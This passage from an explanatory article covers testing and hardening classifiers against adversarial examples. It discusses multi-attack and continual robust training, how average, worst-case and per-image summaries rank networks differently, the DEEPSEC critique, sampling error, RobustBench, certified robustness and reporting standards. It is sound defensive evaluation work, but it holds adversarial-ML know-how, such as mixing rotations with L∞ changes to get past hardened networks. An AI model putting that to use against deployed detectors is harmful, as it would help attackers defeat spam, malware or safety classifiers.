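The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of alteration the defender can anticipate. The trainer runs one attack of each kind on each image, then uses either the average loss or the highest. On CIFAR-10, using the highest loss gained eight points over training on L1 attacks alone, without reducing clean accuracy.

The main drawback of training on several kinds of attack is that each added kind requires more computation. Tramèr and Boneh used 10 attack steps per image for L∞ and 20 for L1, so training on both took three times as many steps as training on L∞ alone. Both CIFAR-10 networks classified their training examples perfectly but got well over a third of attacked test images wrong. They may have memorised the training images because they lacked features that withstand both attacks.

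Adversarial training may not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs much. Training on all nine attacks lowered the spam filter's overall accuracy from 99.33% to 98.93%. The domain-name classifier became better at detecting ordinary malicious names, including those from generators absent from its training data.

An attacker can still mix two kinds of attack, for example by using half of the allowed rotation and half of the L∞ budget. On a linear classifier, mixing two norms is no better than using the stronger attack alone. If an L∞ attack could lower the score by 4 and an L1 attack by 6, using half of each budget would lower it by at most 5. Tramèr and Boneh found that mixing L∞ and L1 was only slightly more effective than choosing between them, cutting accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. A rotation doesn't simply add to the other change, and mixing it with L∞ did more damage. Accuracy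 fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits, although both networks had trained on both kinds of attack.

Combining detectors can catch some of the attacks that a single detector misses. Salman and colleagues flagged a message as spam if any one of three differently designed filters did, including the one trained on two attacks. This raised detection of foreign-letter attacks from 79.7% to around 90%, but it also increases false alarms, because a legitimate message gets through only if all three filters accept it.

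### Updating the network as attacks appear

No list of attacks is complete, and some attacks, such as the digit generator of Dunn and colleagues, don't start from an existing input. A defender can instead fine-tune the network whenever a new attack appears, which takes much less computation than retraining it from scratch. But fine-tuning only on the new attack can undo the network's protection against earlier ones, because it rewards any change that helps against the new attack.

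In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai and colleagues (2025) address this problem by adding a penalty that grows with the distance an attack moves the network's scores. They apply it both in the first round of training and in later updates. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 3 points on a clean image. If no attack of any kind can move either score by more than 1, "cat" still leads by at least 1. More generally, Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack moves the scores.

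In experiments on three image datasets and more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robust accuracy and added little training time. But the limit protects against a new attack only if that attack also changes the scores very little, and training can directly reduce the change only for attacks it includes. An attack whose alterations hardly overlap with those of earlier attacks may still change the scores a lot.

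Updating also leaves the network exposed until someone notices the new attack and collects or reproduces enough examples of it. For the malware detector, 1,500 AIMED examples were enough to raise accuracy from 76% to 95%. Making them one at a time takes about 19 hours at 45 seconds each, which is a modest delay if the defender already has the attacker's tool.

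## How to assess the reliability of a hardened classifier

A useful test of a hardened classifier compares the same network before and after hardening, under at least four attacks: the original attack, the same attack rerun on the hardened weights, a stronger search, and a different kind of alteration. The common ways of summarising the results can lead the tester to prefer different networks.

### An invented example

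Suppose a company has to choose between networks A and B, which have different architectures. It hardens both with the same L∞ training and tests them on the same 1,000 images. The table gives invented figures for the share of images each network classifies correctly before and after hardening.

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% → 88% | 94% → 85% |
| Original attack, made on the undefended network | 3% → 86% | 5% → 66% |
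| The same attack, rerun on the hardened network | 3% → 58% | 5% → 56% |
| Stronger search | 0% → 47% | 0% → 48% |
| Rotation | 35% → 40% | 10% → 46% |
| *Average of the four attacks* | 10% → 58% | 5% → 54% |
| *Most damaging single attack* | 0% → 40% | 0% → 46% |
| *Correct under all four attacks* | 0% → 36% | 0% → 22% |

A has the higher average, B does better under its most damaging attack, and A classifies more images correctly under all four attacks. Each measure fits a different attacker. The average fits one who picks an attack at random for each image, which no real attacker would do. The most damaging single attack fits an attacker who must use the same attack on every image. The last row fits one who tries all four on each image until one works. That is usually the right assumption for security, because an attacker with a copy of the network can check which attempts succeed.

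The average agrees with the last row only because it includes the original attack. Without that attack, B would lead by 50% to 48%. Adding more old attacks that A already resists would raise A's average further.

B does badly in the last row because the stronger search and the rotations fool it on different images. It withstands the search on 48% of images, the rotations on 46%, and both on 22%, which is what one would expect if the two kinds of failure were unrelated (48% of 46% is 22%). A tends to fail on the same images under both. This can't be worked out from the separate accuracies, since B's are consistent with any value from 0% to 46% in the last row. The tester therefore has to record the result for every image under every attack.

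The AMR can also overstate the benefit of hardening. A's AMR is 98% on the original attack, but 41% if an image counts as fooled when any of the four attacks succeeds. Averaging AMRs over several networks can also mislead. In the deepfake study, the average was positive even though the attacks had become more successful.

Hardening raised accuracy on rotated images by 5 points for A and 36 points for B, so it helped B more on those images. To choose a network, though, the company should compare accuracy after hardening rather than the gain.

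### DEEPSEC

A large study can overstate robustness if it relies on old attacks and averages, as *DEEPSEC* (2019), a platform for comparing attacks and defences, did. *DEEPSEC* made adversarial examples on undefended networks, used them against the defended ones, averaged the results and concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, replied that most of them had no robustness against the best attacks then known.

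DEEPSEC described its tests as white-box, but it measured how well adversarial examples made on undefended networks transfer to defended ones. As Carlini points out, an attacker with access to the defended network would at least rerun the attack on it. Marchiori and colleagues and Serrano and colleagues have since measured the same kind of transfer.

The averages also combined results across norms. A robustness score of 60% meant that an attacker who picked a norm at random (L∞ 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%) and then picked an attack at random would fail 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the highest average, although direct attacks had already shown it to be weaker than the method of Mądry and colleagues under every norm.

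DEEPSEC also implemented that method incorrectly. It mixed clean images into the training, used a small network, and stopped after 20 epochs when about 83 were needed. This may be why a weaker kind of adversarial training appeared to beat it. Its attacks had errors too. FGSM fooled one of the digit networks 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC, but 66% of the time when Carlini reimplemented it.

Another mistake was to calculate the attacks' success rates over different sets of images. The study reported that a single-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded 39% of the time against the hardened network, while the multi-step version succeeded only 16.3% of the time. But it had tried only the adversarial examples that already fooled the undefended network, which were 134 of 1,000 for the single-step attack and all 1,000 for the multi-step one. Despite its lower success rate, the multi-step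 attack therefore fooled the hardened network on about 163 images, three times as many as the single-step attack's 52 or so.

### What to repeat for each architecture and seed

Training a network twice with the same recipe but different random seeds gives two different networks, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the images. A company that will deploy one of these networks only needs to test that one. To show that an architecture benefits from adversarial training, however, researchers need to test several networks trained with different seeds, because the claim covers every network the recipe might produce.

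For such a claim, the following has to be done again for each architecture:

- tuning the training settings;
- training an undefended network, as the baseline for the gain;
- tuning the attack, including its step size and loss, since settings that work on one design can fail on another.

For each random seed, the tester has to harden a new network and rerun every search for adversarial examples on its weights, because reusing examples from another seed would make this a transfer attack. The test images should stay the same across seeds.

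An average over few seeds is quite uncertain. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin on the average is about ±5 points for three seeds and ±2.5 for five. When training sometimes collapses, as in Lin's single-step runs on CIFAR-100, an average and a margin describe the results badly, so it is better to list the result for every seed.

An attack's success rate can also vary from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 images at random would explain a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. At that spread of 6.8 points, two single runs of the same attack would differ by 10 points or more about 30% of the time. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, so readers couldn't tell which of the differences it reported were real.

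### Sampling error

Even with one network and one attack, the result depends on which images are in the test. For a measured accuracy *p* on *n* randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 test images and about 10 with 100. Reducing it to 1 point takes nearly 10,000 images, almost the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Researchers are tempted to test on only 100 images when attacks are slow, but if they measure 50% accuracy on so few, the true accuracy could easily be 42% or 58%.

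Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose one network gets 530 of 1,000 images right under attack and another gets 500. If they disagree on only 100 images, split 65 to 35, the difference is 3 points with a margin of error of 2. If they disagree on 400, split 215 to 185, the difference is still 3 points but the margin is 4, so the lead could be chance. This is another reason to keep the result for each image.

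These margins are valid only if the test images resemble those the classifier will process in use. They don't account for untested attacks, however many images the test includes.

### Why attacks give only an upper bound

An adversarial example proves that the network fails on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because the search may have missed an example. Accuracy under a set of attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images, and each new attack can lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

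An attack cannot test every possible alteration of an image. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, each has up to 17 possible values, which allows about 10^3780 versions of the image. AutoAttack tests several thousand of them. Using the gradient makes the search far better than guessing, but how much it misses depends on the network.

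Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, so comparing two networks this way never proves which is more robust. If network A scores 47% and network B scores 45%, the true values might be 30% and 44%, for instance because A masks its gradients. The measured gain from hardening is the difference between two such bounds. It is an upper bound on the true gain only if the undefended network's true robust accuracy is known, as it is when an attack reduces it to zero.

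Raising an attack's perturbation budget is a quick check that can reveal whether the attack is broken. The classifier's accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should fall to chance once the budget is large enough to turn any image plain grey. In DEEPSEC, attacks on images of digits succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, so the attacks must have been at fault. Passing this check doesn't show that an attack is strong at the normal budget.

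### Leaderboards and curves

RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for image classifiers, and its early results show why that was necessary. On its CIFAR-10 list from late 2020, four published defences had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. One of them, a WideResNet-34-10, scored 0.26%, while the best WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data scored 56.17%. The highest score on the list has risen from 65.87% then to 73.71% in April 2026.

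The RobustBench leaderboard can use AutoAttack instead of an attack written for each defence because it limits which classifiers it accepts. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation whenever they classify an image, since AutoAttack is unreliable on all of these. Researchers may also design defences that do well against AutoAttack in particular, so the *RobustBench* paper invites others to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack's results look suspicious.

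Another limitation is that each ranking uses one norm and one perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plotted accuracy over a range of budgets in 2020, and guidelines have long recommended doing so. Most rankings still omit these curves, partly because a fixed-budget attack has to be rerun for every point.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each budget. If the smallest changes it finds for three images are 2, 6 and 11, the accuracy is two-thirds at a budget of 4 and one-third at a budget of 8. The same results give every other point on the curve of accuracy against budget.

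Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles of such attacks. They started with a pool of seven attack methods, some with several random starts or target classes. A simple procedure then repeatedly added computation wherever it brought the ensemble closest to the best results of the whole pool. They chose the ensembles using 17 hardened networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per network.

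At the usual budgets, the largest ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks under L2, on 10 under L1 and on 5 under L∞. Under L2, they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and one ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack remained ahead by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack is therefore still about as good as anything in this pool for L∞, the most common test, but L2 accuracies measured with it alone are probably a little too high.

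The networks' rankings changed considerably across a range of budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of this movement comes from very small or very large budgets, where many networks have similar scores and a few images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks that swapped places under L∞ above the usual budget.

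The norm used for testing can greatly change how robust a classifier appears. Of two ResNet-18 networks from the same research group, the one trained on L∞ scored 57.4% under L∞ attacks and 4.4% under L1 attacks, while the one trained on L2 scored 44.0% and 43.6%. An L∞ leaderboard would put the first network 13 points ahead without showing that it has almost no protection against L1 attacks.

To save computation, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new network if it does worse under the small ensemble than an established one does under the large ensemble, because more attacks can only lower its score. This is a sensible rule for choosing what to test further, but it doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, since a better attack might lower the established network's score even more.

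The ensembles' biggest weakness is that all their attacks follow gradients, so they can't be trusted on a network that masks its gradients. AutoAttack at least includes a search that doesn't use gradients. A careful tester would run both the ensembles and AutoAttack, then have a person or an AI agent write an attack for the particular defence.

### Standards and law

In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft of their taxonomy for NIST, with comments open until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on AI agents and on ways to mitigate them. The draft is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so people who need an agreed procedure for testing a hardened classifier will have to look elsewhere for now. (It writes "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions wrote "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI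 Incident Response Practices* traces the new term to an executive order.)

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Where appropriate, their defences must include measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy, so a company has to choose these and be able to justify its choices.

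The Act originally applied this to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Companies should check the current text for the date that applies to them.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated budget can change the network's prediction on a given input. For a linear classifier, the worst-case score described earlier provides this proof if it is on the correct side of zero. No attack within the budget can then succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

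For a deep network, one method computes the range of values each unit could take if every pixel varied within the budget. It certifies the image if the lowest score in the correct class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range. The ranges usually grow too wide from layer to layer, because the method allows for combinations of values that can't occur together. As a result, it fails to certify many images that are safe.

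Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A small alteration can't shift the vote by much, because the noisy copies of the original and altered images mostly overlap. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the winning class at least a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is above one half, the answer is safe against any L2 change smaller than

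$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. The true share has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong. It also covers only the voting procedure, and the network on its own may still be easy to fool.

Certificates and attacks together give a range for a classifier's robust accuracy. If 38% of the test images are certified and 52% survive every attack, the true robust accuracy on those images is between 38% and 52%. Better proofs can raise the lower figure, and better attacks can lower the upper one.

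A certificate guarantees almost nothing about changes outside its budget, though it carries over slightly to other norms. An L2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also covers an L∞ change of 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, because changing every value by that much stays within the radius. But this is less than a third of the usual L∞ budget, and a slight rotation can change an image by far more than either limit.

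If an attacker may use rotations or different spellings, a network that performs well under many attacks could be a better choice than one certified against tiny pixel changes. A certificate is much stronger evidence than good results under attacks when its perturbation budget accurately describes what an attacker can do.

### Reliability in ordinary use

Many errors come from dirt on the lens, poor light or unusual objects, with no attacker involved. A reliability estimate therefore has to account for how often each kind of input occurs. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method that divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the network errs in each, and weights each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur in use.

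Suppose, for example, that a camera takes 90% of its pictures in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% in fog, and that a classifier gets 0.1%, 2% and 20% of them wrong. The overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.09 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 20\% = 0.47\%$$

Halving the errors in fog would lower the average error rate to 0.37%, a larger reduction than eliminating every error in daylight. An average makes sense here because the weather doesn't depend on where the classifier fails. But an attacker can wait for fog, where the error rate is 20%, and then search for an alteration that works on the particular picture.

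The weights are the hardest part of the method to estimate. Photographs can vary in so many ways that most regions contain no examples, so the frequencies have to come from a model of the data, which may be wrong. They also change when the camera moves to a new location. Still, for a system that faces accidents rather than attackers, a rough estimate from this method is more useful than robust accuracy at 8/255. A classifier that faces both needs both tests, because hardening often lowers clean accuracy and so can improve one result while making the other worse.

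### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a hardened classifier only if the report of the test includes:

- the threat model, with the norms, the budgets and what the attacker knows;
- the architecture, training recipe and training data, and the results for each seed if the claim is about a method;
- which network each attack used to make its examples, and its steps, restarts and loss;
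- what attempts anyone made to adapt an attack to this defence, including failed ones;
- accuracy without an attack, under each attack and under all of them together, before and after hardening;
- the number of test inputs, the margin of error and the kinds of alteration that nobody tested.

The description of the attacks deserves the most space because the measured robustness depends on how well they search for adversarial examples. It is accurate to report "52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, on 1,000 images" but not "52% robust", because the true figure may be lower.

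### When to test again

Results go out of date when the network changes and when attacks improve. In Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev says that attacks are more numerous and powerful than the available defences. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems instead of relying on a fixed defence. The nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go also support this approach.

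How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new architecture | Everything, including the tuning and the undefended baseline |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Every attack, with new searches on the new weights |
| Compressing the network, or resizing or filtering images before they reach it | Every attack, on the complete system |
| A new or improved attack | That attack, on the inputs that have survived so far |
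| Different inputs in use | Every test, on a new sample of inputs |

A classifier needs testing against a full set of attacks after even a small update. Ghamizi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can improve a network's results under PGD but worsen them under AutoAttack.

Testing a classifier against a new attack takes much less work if the tester has kept the earlier results for each image. In the invented example, classifier A labeled only 360 of the 1,000 images correctly under all four attacks. A fifth attack needs to run only on those 360, and if it makes A mislabel 90 of them, the share of images labeled correctly under every attack falls from 36% to 27%.
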